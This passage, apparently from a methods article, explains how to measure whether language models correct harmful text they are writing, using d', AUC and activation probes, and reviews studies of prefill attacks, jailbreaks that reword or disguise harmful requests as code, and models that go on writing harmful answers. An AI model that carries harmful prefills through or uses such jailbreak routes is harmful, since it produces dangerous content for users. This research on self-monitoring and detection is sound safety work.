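| Qwen2 1.5B | 12.6% | 13.0% |

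Larger models did not reliably do better. Several models, such as ChatGLM4, corrected themselves less often as the harmful beginning grew longer. In Llama2-Chat and Vicuna, the rate fell, then rose. When Xu and colleagues allowed longer continuations, these two models corrected themselves more often, and the rate rose overall with the length of the beginning. One explanation is that more harmful text provides more evidence of harm. Another is that some models give the harmful content before adding a warning. Under a 32-token limit, late warnings count as misses, so a tester should state how many tokens the model was given to correct itself.

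A more basic problem with C²-Eval as a test of self-monitoring is that its requests are themselves harmful, such as asking how to write a good death threat. A model that breaks off may be reacting to the request rather than to its own text, so the benchmark measures something close to late refusal. It also has no harmless examples, so Llama3-Instruct's 96% could come from excellent detection or from a readiness to break off almost any answer.

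Llama2-Chat corrected itself more often on severe and medium harms than on modest ones. Xu and colleagues assigned severity by topic, counting violence and drugs as severe, and insults and copyright as modest. Severity may lower the threshold for correction, but violence also stands out more than a breach of copyright does, and safety training may have concentrated on it, so the comparison can't separate these explanations.

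### Matched passages

In the paracetamol example, whether the answer is harmful depends on the question. A tester can use this to make the harmful and harmless passages identical, word for word:

| | User has 500 mg tablets | User has 1 g tablets |
|---|---|---|
| Answer allows up to eight in 24 hours | Harmless | Harmful |
| Answer allows up to four in 24 hours | Harmless, but stricter than necessary | Harmless |

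If the model corrects "eight" for the 1 g tablets but not for the 500 mg ones, the reason can't be the style of the passage or an alarming word in it. The bottom row shows whether mentioning 1 g tablets makes the model correct itself more often, regardless of the answer. A model might reasonably raise the limit of four for the 500 mg tablets, so the tester should count those corrections separately.

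This trick works for harms that depend on a detail of the question. Testing for other harms requires a pair of passages that differ in a few words, such as "there is no daily limit" and "there is a strict daily limit". In either case, both passages should come at the same point in the answer.

To vary severity and salience separately, the tester needs passages of all four kinds:

| | Easy to notice | Hard to notice |
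|---|---|---|
| Severe | There is no daily limit on the tablets | Eight 1 g tablets in 24 hours are fine |
| Mild | An insult to the user for needing painkillers | Advice to stay in bed for a few days, which can slow recovery from back pain |

Different people should rate the severity of the harm and its salience. Pharmacists or doctors can judge how much damage each passage would do if the user followed it. Other readers can see the same passages for a few seconds each, mixed with harmless ones, and mark any that seem wrong. The share of readers who mark a passage measures its salience. The tested model's correction rate can't serve as that measure, because "the model misses subtle harms" would then be true by definition. Salience may differ between people and models, so ratings from a second model are a useful check.

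The harmless passages need to be chosen as carefully as the harmful ones. If they are all about plainly safe topics, such as hot-water bottles, even a crude monitor will raise no false alarms, and d' will be misleadingly high. Some of them should look alarming, such as a passage that gives a correct opioid dose or one that quotes dangerous advice to warn against it.

### Text the model wrote and text a tester supplied

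The best test passages would be harmful slips the model made without being prompted to. But if one answer in 10,000 contained such a slip, collecting 200 would take about two million answers and a reliable way to find the slips. Most testers instead write the harmful beginning of an answer themselves and have the model continue it. The model may then react to the unfamiliar wording as well as to the harm.

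Several compromises keep the text close to what the model would write. A tester can change one word in the model's own correct answer, such as "four" to "eight". Xu and colleagues suggest obtaining harmful answers from each tested model with a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get round its safety training. They didn't do this themselves because they wanted a ready-made benchmark. The answer beginnings they used came from Llama-family models, so the wording was probably less like some tested models' own writing than others'.

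Wang and colleagues inserted reasoning that argued for trivial preferences, and found that recognising an insertion and resisting it depend on different cues. When another model rephrased the inserted reasoning, Claude models recognised it much more often but returned to their usual answer about as often as before. Whether a model returned depended mainly on content. The odds of returning were 6.5 to 32 times higher, depending on the model, when the text argued against the model's usual preference than when it argued for it. This is mildly reassuring for correction tests, which count changes of course rather than recognition, although the preferences in this study had nothing to do with harm.

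Wang and colleagues also used transcripts in which an assistant takes seriously harmful actions. Claude Opus 4.5 labeled 88% of them as not its own. They had no comparable transcripts that Opus had written, so the false alarm rate is unknown, and the model may give the same label to any transcript that looks bad enough. When they replaced a turn in an ordinary conversation and let the model continue without asking whether it had written the text, only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 ever flagged the change, and they rarely did.

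In *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026) gave ten open models harmful requests, along with beginnings of answers that led the models to comply. They then asked the models, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?" On requests where the supplied beginning had changed whether the model refused, the models said they had intended the answer 25.3% of the time on average.

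Nguyen and colleagues asked the same question about answers the models had given without interference, which provides the false alarm rate that most other studies lack. Qwen3-14B disowned 87.3% of the manipulated answers and 13.2% of its own, for a d' of about 2.3 and a c close to zero. Qwen3-4B's replies carried almost no information. It disowned 94.5% of the harmful answers where the manipulation had worked, a higher rate than Qwen3-14B's, but it disowned its own answers about as often.

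Even the result for Qwen3-14B doesn't show that the model can recognize its own text. Its own answers to these requests were typically refusals, which it could tell from harmful advice by content alone. To separate recognition from a reaction to harm, Nguyen and colleagues inserted harmless, unrelated text of the same length. The Qwen models disowned these insertions no more often than their own answers, which suggests that they had been reacting to harm. Gemma models reacted to the harmless insertions at least as strongly as to the harmful ones, perhaps because the harmless text was irrelevant to the request.

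The wording of the question also mattered. When Nguyen and colleagues asked whether anyone had tampered with the response, the three larger Qwen models almost always said no, even when someone had. Training improved replies to the first question in all six of the trained models with at least 8 billion parameters, but most of the trained models became more likely to go along with a harmful beginning, in one case by 28.6 percentage points. Asking a follow-up question is therefore a poor substitute for counting how often a model corrects itself while writing.

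If the harmful and harmless passages come from the same source, unfamiliar wording should make the model correct both kinds more often. The hit rate will then be too high, but d' should change little. This no longer holds if the harmful passages are less familiar to the model than the harmless ones, for instance because the model would never give such advice. A tester can check for this by comparing the average probability the model assigns to the words in each kind of passage. Inspecting the exact text that reaches the model also helps. In one of Wang and colleagues' tests, the evaluation software had added hidden formatting tags to some messages, and Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned them as a sign that the text was not its own.

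### What counts as a correction

The easiest way to find corrections is to search for typical phrases. *The Value Axis* (2026) marks a solution to a competition mathematics problem as backtracking if it contains any of 13 phrases, including "Wait", "Actually" and "Hmm". By this rule, 1,584 of 4,550 solutions backtracked. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026) uses a similar list, also for mathematics, and reports a manual check of 100 matches, of which 94% were real corrections or recalculations. That check can't reveal corrections the list missed, such as "That dose is too high". The list would also do worse on health advice, where it could mistake a sensible warning, such as "a common mistake is to take two products that contain paracetamol", for a correction.

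A judge model can read for meaning, but it also makes errors. Xu and colleagues compared GPT-4o's verdicts with human judgements on 100 continuations. GPT-4o reported a correction in 14.6% of the continuations that had none and missed 15.4% of the real corrections. At those rates, scores would range from about 15% for a model that never corrected itself to about 85% for one that always did. Vicuna scored roughly 15%, but Llama3-Instruct scored 96%, so the judge's error rates must differ between models.

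Such errors distort d' especially badly. Suppose a model really corrects 30% of harmful passages and 1% of harmless ones, which gives a d' of 1.8. With this judge, the tester would see about 36% and 15%, and d' would fall below 0.7. When false alarms are rare, someone can fix this with little work by reading every harmless continuation that the judge marked as a correction.

Silent changes of direction are the hardest to label. After "no more than eight in 24 hours", a model might go on to say "four tablets is the most you should take in a day", without remarking on the contradiction. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, met this problem in a study of reasoning errors. They took correct step-by-step solutions by Gemma-2-9B-IT, altered one step, deleted everything after it and had the model continue. A judge model sorted most of the ambiguous continuations, with these results:

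| Questions | Corrected the error openly | Silently ignored it | Followed it to a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 1.6% | 94.5% | 3.9% |
| Multiple-choice knowledge | 36.3% | 41.5% | 22.3% |
| Harder reasoning | 21.7% | 37.4% | 40.9% |
| All 21,238 continuations | 26.9% | 45.3% | 27.8% |

The overall figure of 27% for self-correction is too high. Jia and Mu had two people label 500 of the continuations without seeing the original labels. Of the 119 that the study had labelled as self-corrections, the two people counted 86 as silent. Often the model had carried on with the right value and never mentioned the error. The judge's instructions also affected the labels a lot. Among continuations that reached the right answer, the share labelled as silent ranged from 4.0% to 89.2% across four versions of the prompt. The version that gave 89.2% agreed best with the human labels,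 and it would put open self-correction at about 8% of all continuations.

The share of cases in which the model followed the error is more trustworthy, because it depends mostly on the final answer. It varied with how hard the questions were for the model. With altered numbers, it was 3.9% in school mathematics and 64.5% in a set of multi-step arithmetic problems. Larger numerical errors hardly changed the share. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model trained to reason, followed the error in 3% to 17% of cases, depending on the questions. These results concern mistakes in reasoning, not harm, and all of them come from altered solutions, so they don't provide a false alarm rate.

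When nobody reads a model's working, the model can silently ignore an error, because only the final answer matters. In an answer to a user, the harmful sentence stays on the screen, and someone who reads first "eight" and then "four" has to guess which is right. A tester should therefore label silent changes separately and report the hit rate both with and without them. The same definition of a correction must apply to harmful and harmless passages. In a harmless passage, a silent change might mean moving from a correct dose to a different one.

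Judges find silent changes more reliably if the question is concrete. McKenzie and colleagues asked a judge to rate, from 0 to 10, how far an off-topic answer had returned to the topic. A person who didn't know the judge's ratings gave the responses it had rated 8 or higher an average of only 3.3. Some of these responses had never left the topic, and others were in another language. For the paracetamol test, the tester would do better to ask the judge how many tablets a day the continuation allows, then compare that number with the one in the supplied beginning.

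Some continuations are empty. Jia and Mu inserted statements of a false final answer into Llama-3.1-8B's solutions to school mathematics problems, and in 97.7% of cases the model treated the statement as the end of the solution and wrote nothing more. In a test of harm, an empty continuation is a miss if the beginning was harmful and a correct rejection if it was harmless. A high share of empty continuations suggests that the beginnings look finished and that the tester should cut them off earlier.

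### From counts to d'

Suppose a model corrects 30 of 100 harmful passages and none of 100 harmless ones. With the half-case adjustment, which avoids a rate of zero, the rates become 30.5/101 and 0.5/101, or 30.2% and 0.5%. This gives a d' of 2.1 and a c of 1.5. It is best to apply the adjustment to every rate in a comparison, not only the extreme ones, so that all models are treated the same.

The adjusted figure still depends on the size of the test. If the model had corrected 300 of 1,000 harmful passages and none of 1,000 harmless ones, d' would be 2.8, although the observed rates are the same. The adjustment makes the calculation possible but doesn't give the true false alarm rate.

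When a test produces no false alarms, reporting a range for d' is more honest than reporting a single value. If an event never occurs in n independent trials, the 95% upper limit on its rate is about 3/n. No false alarms in 100 passages is therefore compatible with a rate of up to 3%, and none in 1,000 passages with a rate of up to 0.3%. With a hit rate of 30%, d' is at least about 1.4 in the smaller test and 2.2 in the larger one, ignoring the uncertainty in the hit rate. Using harder harmless passages also helps, because if the model sometimes corrects them, the tester can measure its false-alarm rate directly.

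Repeated continuations of one passage are not independent trials, so even twenty of them provide little information about how the model handles harmful text in general. When the total number of continuations is limited, the tester learns more by adding passages than by generating more continuations of each. To estimate the uncertainty in d', the tester can repeatedly sample pairs of passages at random with replacement, keeping all the continuations of a pair together, and measure how much d' varies across the samples.

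### Restarts in a model pushed off topic

McKenzie and colleagues come closest to the full procedure because they measured restarts both with and without a disturbance, but they studied relevance, not harm. They had Llama-3.3-70B answer 38 everyday questions, such as how to organise a closet or calculate a probability. While the model wrote, they added an unrelated topic to its activations at every token, a technique called steering. They found these topics with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into many features, some with a recognisable meaning. Claude 4.5 Haiku then looked for explicit restarts and scored each attempt at an answer from 0 to 100.

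In one case, the question was about probability and the added feature was about body positions. The model wrote about standing, sitting and lying down, then broke off with "Wait, I made a mistake!" and explained probability. The score rose from 0 to 75. The new explanation lost points for an out-of-place reference to Snell's law, which describes how light bends.

Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 7.4% of 4,877 steered answers, and in 3.8% the last attempt was better than the first. Four smaller models restarted in at most 1.2%. None of the 7,892 unsteered answers, which came from several models, contained a restart. When four other judge models rescored 1,000 of the answers, pairs of judges agreed 90–96% of the time on whether an answer contained a restart, and all the judges ranked Llama-3.3-70B first.

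Restarts were most common at intermediate steering strengths. Weak steering left most answers on topic, so there was little to correct. Strong steering turned answers into repetition or nonsense, and the model could no longer recover. A low correction rate can therefore mean that the model has too little evidence of a problem or that it can no longer act on that evidence, and testing only one strength can't distinguish the two. The rate also depends on how the strength is set. When McKenzie and colleagues applied the same strength to every feature instead of adjusting it for each one, restarts peaked at only 2.7%.

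To test whether the model needed the steering itself as a cue to restart, McKenzie and colleagues cut off steered answers and had the model continue them without steering. It restarted in 7.0% of cases when the answer was cut off after 500 characters, 13.5% after 1,100, 11.3% after 1,500 and 11.9% after 2,000. Each rate comes from only 13 to 26 restarts, so the differences between lengths may be chance. But reading its own off-topic text was sometimes enough to make the model restart.

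Adding one sentence of instruction had a much larger effect than the length of the text. When McKenzie and colleagues told Llama-3.3-70B to stop and return to the question if it noticed that it was drifting, it restarted in 31.7% of steered answers and improved in 14.8%. About half of its restarts helped, much as before, so the instruction made the model try more often without making its attempts better. McKenzie and colleagues report no unsteered answers with this instruction, so we cannot tell whether it only lowered the model's threshold for restarting, which would also cause needless restarts, or improved its evidence of drift as well.

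Fine-tuning had a similar effect. McKenzie and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on invented answers that each contained an off-topic passage, an admission of the mistake and a new attempt. They trained it only on the part from the admission onwards, so that it would not learn to go off topic. The more of these examples the training data contained, the more often the model restarted under steering, but the share of restarts that improved the answer stayed the same. The experiment covered one training method on one small model, and the steering continued throughout each answer, which may have limited the quality of second attempts.

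They also looked for the source of the restarts inside Llama-3.3-70B and picked out 26 features whose activity differed between answers that matched their question and answers paired with the wrong question. Switching all 26 off during steering lowered the restart rate from 7.4% to 5.5%, while switching off random features that were equally active did not lower it. So these features contribute to restarts, but most restarts happen without them. The features do not simply detect off-topic text, because about half were no more active in mismatched answers than in matching ones. In a smaller test with new questions, switching off only the features that were more active in matching answers also reduced restarts.

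## Reading the evidence inside the model with probes

Correction counts show how well a model acts on harm in its own text, but its activations may contain better evidence of that harm than its corrections reflect. A probe measures that evidence separately.

### Building a probe

Most of the probes described here read the residual stream, a list of numbers for each token that every layer reads and adds to. In Gemma 3 27B, the list has 5,376 numbers and there are 62 layers, so a tester has 62 versions of the list to choose from at every token. Building a probe takes five steps:

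1. Collect labelled harmful and harmless passages and divide them into a training set, a validation set and a test set. Keep matched pairs together, and take at least part of the test set from sources that the other two sets don't contain.
2. Run the model on each passage and save the activations at one or more chosen tokens, for every layer.
3. Fit a logistic regression to the training set for each combination of layer and token.
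4. Use the validation set to choose the best combination.
5. Score the test set once and calculate the area under the ROC curve (AUC).

Logistic regression gives each activation a weight, adds up the weighted activations and turns the sum into a probability of harm:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−s), where s = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + b

Here a₁, a₂ and so on are the activations, w₁, w₂ and so on are their weights, and b is a constant. Fitting means finding the weights that best reproduce the labels. The weights define a direction in the activations, and a passage scores higher the further its activations lie along it. A simpler method is to subtract the average activations of the harmless passages from those of the harmful ones and use the difference as the direction.

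A probe doesn't need much data. Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, used 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests to fit directions in each of 12 small models. The difference between the average activations for the two sets reached a mean AUC of 0.975, and a direction optimised for AUC reached 0.982. These figures are for users' requests, not for text the models wrote.

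With thousands of weights and only a few hundred passages, a logistic regression probe can reproduce the training labels perfectly even if the labels are random. Testers therefore add a penalty for large weights and ignore the probe's accuracy on its training set.

### From the probe's score to d'

If the two evidence curves are normal and equally wide, the AUC converts directly into a sensitivity:

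d' = √2 · z(AUC)

This follows because the AUC is the chance that a random harmful passage outscores a random harmless one. The difference between the two scores has an average of d' and a standard deviation of √2, because their variances add. The AUC is the chance that this difference is above zero, which equals the share of the standard bell curve below d'/√2, and solving for d' gives the formula.

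| AUC | d' |
|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.36 |
| 0.75 | 0.95 |
| 0.90 | 1.81 |
| 0.95 | 2.33 |
| 0.98 | 2.90 |
| 0.99 | 3.29 |
| 0.999 | 4.37 |

Small differences in AUC near the top of the scale matter but are hard to measure. With 100 passages of each kind, a measured AUC of 0.95 is compatible with a true d' from about 2.0 to 2.9. A measured AUC of exactly 1 makes the estimated d' infinite, so the tester can only report a lower limit for d'.

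We can quickly check the assumption of equal widths by using the AUC to predict a hit rate and comparing it with the observed one. Llorente-Saguer's AUC of 0.982 implies a d' of 2.97, which predicts 74% hits at a false alarm rate of 1%. The observed hit rate was reasonably close, at 79.7%. A safety classifier with 9 billion parameters had an AUC of 0.94 on the same requests, which predicts 45% hits at the same false alarm rate, but its observed hit rate was only 30%. For that classifier, a d' calculated from the AUC would overstate performance at strict thresholds.

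The next step is to compare the probe's d' with the d' of the model's corrections on the same passages. The tester should read the activations at the end of the supplied beginning, before the model adds anything, because the probe might otherwise detect the correction itself. Suppose the probe has an AUC of 0.95, and the model corrects 30% of the harmful passages and 1% of the harmless ones. The probe's d' is then 2.33 and the model's is 1.80. A monitor that used all the evidence the probe detected would correct 50% of the harmful passages at the same 1% false alarm rate. The gap in sensitivity therefore accounts for 20 percentage points of the misses, and the high threshold accounts for the other 50.

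If the model's d' is clearly higher than the probe's, the tester has probably read the wrong layer or token, or trained the probe on too little data. Even when a probe scores low, the model may still have the evidence elsewhere or in a form that a weighted sum can't capture.

### Wrong answers to trivia questions

*How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed comparison of a model's verdicts with its activations. It covers factual errors that the model judged on request, so its figures don't measure how well a model detects harm or corrects itself without being asked.

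The researchers wanted to know whether language models have first-order or second-order confidence. In a first-order system, the signal that selects an answer is also the only measure of confidence in it. For a language model, this signal is the probability it gives to the answer's tokens. In a second-order system, a partly separate evaluation follows the answer and can disagree with it, much as a person who can't recall a name may still recognise that a suggested name is wrong.

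Gemma 3 27B gave short answers to 7,227 general knowledge questions from TriviaQA and chose one of ten confidence labels, such as "Almost certain", for each answer. A new prompt then gave it each question with its own answer, and it replied "Y" or "N" to indicate whether the answer was correct. When it then answered the questions again, its accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.2%.

Kumaran and colleagues count a "Y" for a correct answer as a hit. If we treat errors as the signal instead, the model flagged about 32% of its errors (hits) and 2% of its correct answers (false alarms). Swapping the roles leaves d' at 1.67 but changes c from −1.34 to 1.34. The model therefore had fairly good evidence of its errors but a high threshold for flagging them. At the midpoint threshold, it would have flagged about 80% of its errors and 20% of its correct answers.

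For 1,929 of the questions, the model also judged wrong answers written by GPT-4o, called foils. A hard foil was plausible, an easy foil was on the right subject but clearly wrong, and an unrelated foil came from a different subject. In the table, errors are the signal. The last column, calculated from d' and c, shows how far the threshold lies above the centre of the curve for correct answers, in standard deviations.

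| Wrong answer | Flagged | d' | c | Threshold above correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own | 41% | 1.78 | 1.14 | 2.0 |
| Hard foil | 69% | 2.57 | 0.78 | 2.1 |
| Easy foil | 89% | 3.07 | 0.33 | 1.9 |
| Unrelated foil | 98% | 5.08 | 0.14 | 2.7 |

The less plausible the wrong answer, the better the model detected it. This is the clearest measurement so far of salience affecting sensitivity, although it concerns facts rather than harm. Most of the fall in c reflects the curve for wrong answers moving further from the curve for correct ones, although Kumaran and colleagues take it as a sign that the model's bias towards approving answers weakened. The last column shows that the threshold hardly moved relative to correct answers in the first three rows and was, if anything, higher for unrelated foils.

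The difference in detection between the model's own errors and hard foils is harder to interpret. The model makes its own errors on questions it can't answer, but it had answered most of the foil questions correctly. It may have detected more of the foils because it knew the right answers rather than because the foils were less plausible.

Kumaran and colleagues read the model's activations at the line break directly after the answer, before the request to check it. A token's activations can depend only on the text up to that point, so the request couldn't have influenced them. A logistic regression probe on the layer 30 activations predicted the model's later "Y" or "N" with an AUC of 0.986. The best prediction without activations used the answer's probability, the stated confidence and whether the answer was correct, and it reached 0.908. The gap was wider among wrong answers alone, at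 0.958 against 0.715. A classifier that used only the words and lengths of the question and answer reached 0.564, so the probe wasn't relying on wording alone.

An AUC of 0.986 converts to a d' of 3.1, but this isn't comparable with the model's d' of 1.67, because the probe learned to predict the model's verdict rather than whether the answer was wrong. The probe's score had a correlation of 0.46 with correctness, which corresponds to a separation of only about 1.2 standard deviations between right and wrong answers. The result shows that the verdict had largely formed before anyone asked for it, but not that the model had better evidence of its errors than its verdicts reflected. Testing this would require a probe trained on whether the answers were correct.

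A first-order system could detect some of its errors by flagging every answer with a low probability, although Kumaran and colleagues argue that it can't detect them at all, because the chosen answer is always the one with the highest probability. In their data, the answer's probability separated correct from wrong answers with an AUC of 0.76, slightly better than the model's stated confidence (0.74). The better evidence for a second-order system is that, among wrong answers, stated confidence predicted which ones the model would flag (AUC 0.74), but probability did not (0.48). This favors something like a speaker listening to what they have said over a monitor of the conflict between candidate words, at least when the model judges a finished answer.

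Kumaran and colleagues then intervened on the activations in 1,000 trials. They first replaced the input for the answer's tokens with averages, which reduced d' from 1.17 to 0.09. Next they restored the original activations at a single token and layer:

| Restored token | Best layer | d' after restoring |
|---|---|---|
| Last token of the answer | 15 | 1.23 |
| Line break after the answer | 30 | 0.89 |
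| Last token of the prompt | 35 | 1.25 |
| Token after the line break | none | No recovery |

The information appears to move from the answer to the line break and then to the place where the model gives its verdict. Restoring the line break alone recovered about three quarters of the lost sensitivity. A probe could also predict the verdict from the next token, but restoring that token did nothing, so a probe can read information at a place where that information doesn't affect the model's behavior.

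Removing the information at the line break alone made almost no difference, because the last token of the answer carried it too. At layer 27, removing it from the last answer token left a d' of 0.82, and removing it from both tokens left 0.31. Someone who tested only the line break could have wrongly concluded that the model doesn't use the information there.

The model in this study also often found errors that it failed to fix. It changed 97% of the wrong answers it had flagged, but only about a third of its changed answers became correct. Nothing in its earlier behavior predicted which changes would succeed, but a probe predicted this weakly, with an AUC of 0.614, or a d' of 0.4.

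### Harmful text and the choice of token

In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) applied probes to harmful answers. They gave gemma-2-9b-it harmful requests from four datasets, each with the first 500 tokens of a harmful answer. The model refused within the next 50 tokens in at most 1.3% of cases.

At regular intervals, their software makes a temporary copy of the conversation and inserts the marker that normally opens a new assistant turn. The probe reads the activations at the part of the marker that names the assistant's role, not at the answer's own tokens. After 500 harmful tokens, it flagged between 99.7% and 100% of the answers, depending on the dataset. It raised false alarms on only 0.4% of answers to XSTest, a set of safe requests that contain alarming words, such as a question about how to "kill" a Python process.

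These figures give a d' of about 5.4, but the 0.4% is a single false alarm among XSTest's 250 safe requests, and the true rate could be 2%. We can't calculate a matching d' for the model's behavior because Zhang and colleagues did not measure how often it breaks off harmless answers. If the model used evidence as good as the probe's, a hit rate of 1.3% would put its threshold almost eight standard deviations above the average harmless answer. More likely, the model doesn't use this evidence while writing, or doesn't have it until the inserted marker prompts it.

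The task was also easy because the harmful answers were blatant. Zhang and colleagues got them from a GPT model that they had fine-tuned to comply with any request, and the answers gave explicit instructions averaging more than 3,500 tokens. A probe that catches these might still miss an answer that recommends eight tablets when the limit is four.

The probe could also have learned to recognise one model's style instead of harm, because the harmful training texts came from the jailbroken GPT model too, while the harmless ones came from two other collections. The probe did catch most of the harmful answers that Gemma itself wrote in response to adversarial prompts, which is some evidence against this. But the requests in those tests were harmful as well, and the probe may have been responding to them.

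Zhang and colleagues report that the last token the model had generated was a poor place to look for evidence of harm. As the answer grew longer, harmful and harmless texts became harder to separate at that token and easier to separate at the inserted marker. The researchers conclude that the evidence is concentrated in the marker.

Other probes have read ordinary tokens successfully. *When Do Model Internals Help?* (Guan, Chen and Pan, 2026) tested four kinds of probe on complete answers that Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct had written itself. The probe that read only the last token had an AUC of 0.972 (d' 2.7), and one that averaged over all tokens had 0.982 (d' 3.0).

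Guan and colleagues' test on unfinished answers helps reconcile the results. The last-token probe caught 61.8% of harmful answers and raised a false alarm on 14.5% of safe ones, a d' of only 1.4. A probe that combined readings over a moving stretch of tokens caught 91.3%, with false alarms on 1.7%, a d' of 3.5. A single token in the middle of a sentence may mostly carry information about the next word, while the end of an answer or an average over many tokens gives a clearer reading of the whole text. Zhang and colleagues compared their marker with single tokens, so their result doesn't show that generated text carries little evidence.

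For research on self-correction, ordinary tokens have an important advantage over the inserted marker because they show what the model had computed while writing, without any added cue. The marker may itself prompt the model to evaluate its text, like the phrase that Zhao, Wang and colleagues appended to unfinished answers. A tester can read both and compare the results. If harm is detectable only at the marker, the model may have had no usable evidence of it when choosing its next word.

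Guan and colleagues also tested two classifiers that read only the text. Both did slightly better on complete answers than any of the probes, with AUCs of 0.995 and 0.996. So a high AUC doesn't show that a probe has detected information about the model's intentions that isn't in the text. Most of the information is in the words, and the probe shows only that the model's activations contain it too.

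### Harmfulness and refusal

If a probe is trained on requests that a model refuses and requests that it answers, we can't tell whether it detects harm or the coming refusal, because the two nearly always occur together. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, studied the exceptions, where models answer a harmful request or refuse a harmless one. The activations for these exceptions clustered by harmfulness at the last token of the user's request, so a harmful request that the model answered had activations similar to those of harmful requests it refused. At the last token of the whole prompt, after the marker that starts the assistant's turn, the activations clustered by whether the model would refuse.

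Zhao, Huang and colleagues calculated a harmfulness direction at the first position and a refusal direction at the second. In Llama 2, the cosine similarity between them was about 0.1, where 0 means perpendicular and 1 means identical. Adding either direction to the activations made the model refuse harmless requests, so refusals alone couldn't show that the directions differ in meaning.

The researchers therefore asked the model, "Could this user prompt cause harm?" and told it to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. For a request about making a cake, the model answered "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction left it at "No".

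The first result is stronger. Models often begin with "Certainly" when they comply, so a direction that merely pushed towards refusal wouldn't produce that answer. The second result is ambiguous because "No" is both the right answer and a typical way to refuse. The refusal direction might leave the model's assessment unchanged, as Zhao, Huang and colleagues conclude, or it might just make "No" more likely regardless of the assessment.

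Llorente-Saguer found further support for the separation in models with the refusal direction edited out of their weights. Harmful requests were as easy to detect in these models as in the originals, with AUCs within 0.003 of each other. This evidence, too, comes from users' requests.

In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) extended the method to the text a model writes. They averaged the activations over the first 32 tokens of each answer. They then found a harmfulness direction by comparing harmful answers with harmless ones, and a refusal direction by comparing refusals with harmful answers. The two directions were almost at right angles in a late layer of Llama-3.1-8B but shared a single axis in an earlier one, so a tester who reads only the earlier layer could mistake one for the other.

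Chua and colleagues then applied these directions to successful jailbreaks. When an attack reworded a harmful request in more innocent terms, the harmfulness signal was low at the end of the request. It became strong once the model was writing the harmful answer, but the model continued. When the attack disguised the request as computer code, the signal during writing was weaker but still higher than for harmless answers.

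This is more direct evidence about the model's own harmful text than the tests with requests, but it has two weaknesses. The harmful and harmless answers were about different subjects, so the direction may partly reflect subject matter. Chua and colleagues also show the signal for each kind of attack at the token where it peaked, which is good evidence that the signal is strong at some point in the answer, but not that it is strong at every point where the model could have stopped.

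Their results also complicate the idea that the model detects harm but has no refusal signal. For two of the three attacks, the refusal signal was also high while the model was writing. They suggest that the signal came too late to redirect an answer already under way. Finding both signals would therefore not be enough to predict that the model will correct itself.

The distinction between harm and refusal also matters for the probe of Zhang and colleagues, because the inserted marker is where models normally prepare to refuse. In Gemma 2, they found that features associated with refusal were almost inactive in the harmful text and became active at the marker. Their probe may therefore be detecting refusal triggered by the marker. A tester could check this by including harmless text that the model tends to refuse, such as a correct answer about opioid doses. The probe should score this text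 low if it detects harm and high if it detects refusal.

### Topic, wording and other shortcuts

A probe learns any difference that separates the two groups of training passages, whether or not it has to do with harm. Llorente-Saguer noticed that the requests in a common harmful dataset, AdvBench, all ended with a full stop, while most of those in the harmless dataset Alpaca did not. Punctuation alone would have separated the two datasets almost perfectly, so Llorente-Saguer removed it before fitting the directions.

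Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) showed in *False Sense of Security* how badly such shortcuts can mislead. They trained each probe on users' requests from one harmful and one harmless dataset. The probes were more than 98% accurate on new requests from the same datasets, but much less accurate on other datasets. For example, a probe for Llama-3.1-8B was 99.5% accurate on requests from the same sources as its training data, but flagged only 29.0% of harmful requests from HarmBench and 41.7% of those from AdvBench. It also flagged 14.0% of harmless requests from Dolly.

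These figures correspond to a d' of about 5 on the familiar datasets and 0.5 to 0.9 on the new ones. Sensitivity itself therefore fell, since a badly placed threshold alone would have left d' about the same. One likely cause is the form of the requests. In the training data, the harmful examples were mostly questions and the harmless ones mostly instructions. The new harmful datasets consist mostly of instructions, so a probe that had learned to recognise questions would miss them.

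Wang, Wei and colleagues then had GPT-4o replace the dangerous content of harmful requests but keep their structure, so "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". They also had it paraphrase these harmless versions to change the structure too. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B on AdvBench, where the probe had flagged about 99.5% of the original harmful requests.

| Harmless comparison | Flagged | d' |
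|---|---|---|
| Same structure as the harmful request | 79.4% | 1.8 |
| Paraphrased | 4.0% | 4.3 |

With the same probe and the same harmful requests, changing the wording of the harmless examples but not their meaning changed d' by 2.5. Wang, Wei and colleagues conclude that the probes rely on surface patterns instead of meaning. A d' of 1.8 suggests that the probe detected some of the difference in content, although that figure is uncertain because the hit rate is close to 100%. A simple word-count classifier also did nearly as well as the probes on familiar data, with accuracy above 95% for most combinations of datasets.

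Not every probe fails on new data. Llorente-Saguer's directions worked well on a test set that included two harmful datasets and one difficult harmless dataset from outside the training data. That study removed the final punctuation from its harmful and harmless training instructions, so the form of a request revealed less about whether it was harmful. Researchers should therefore remove obvious shortcuts first and then check for any they missed.

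#### Matched topics

The paracetamol passages show why training examples need careful matching. Suppose a tester trains a probe only on answers that allow eight tablets. These answers are harmful for 1 g tablets and harmless for 500 mg tablets, so the probe can get every case right by detecting "1 g" in the question. Adding answers that allow four tablets prevents this, because they are harmless for both strengths.

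A probe could still classify all four combinations correctly without any information about the daily dose, by giving one point for "eight" and one for "1 g" and flagging any passage with two points. Training the probe on some medicines and testing it on others rules this out, provided that the safe number of tablets differs between them, because a probe that had only learned to add up two words would then fail.

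The tester should also train a classifier on word counts alone, using the same training and test passages as the probe. If the classifier does as well as the probe on the matched passages, wording may explain the probe's result, although both could be responding to genuine signs of harm in the text. If the classifier performs at chance and the probe does better, the activations reflect how the words combine, which word counts don't capture.

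#### Shuffled labels

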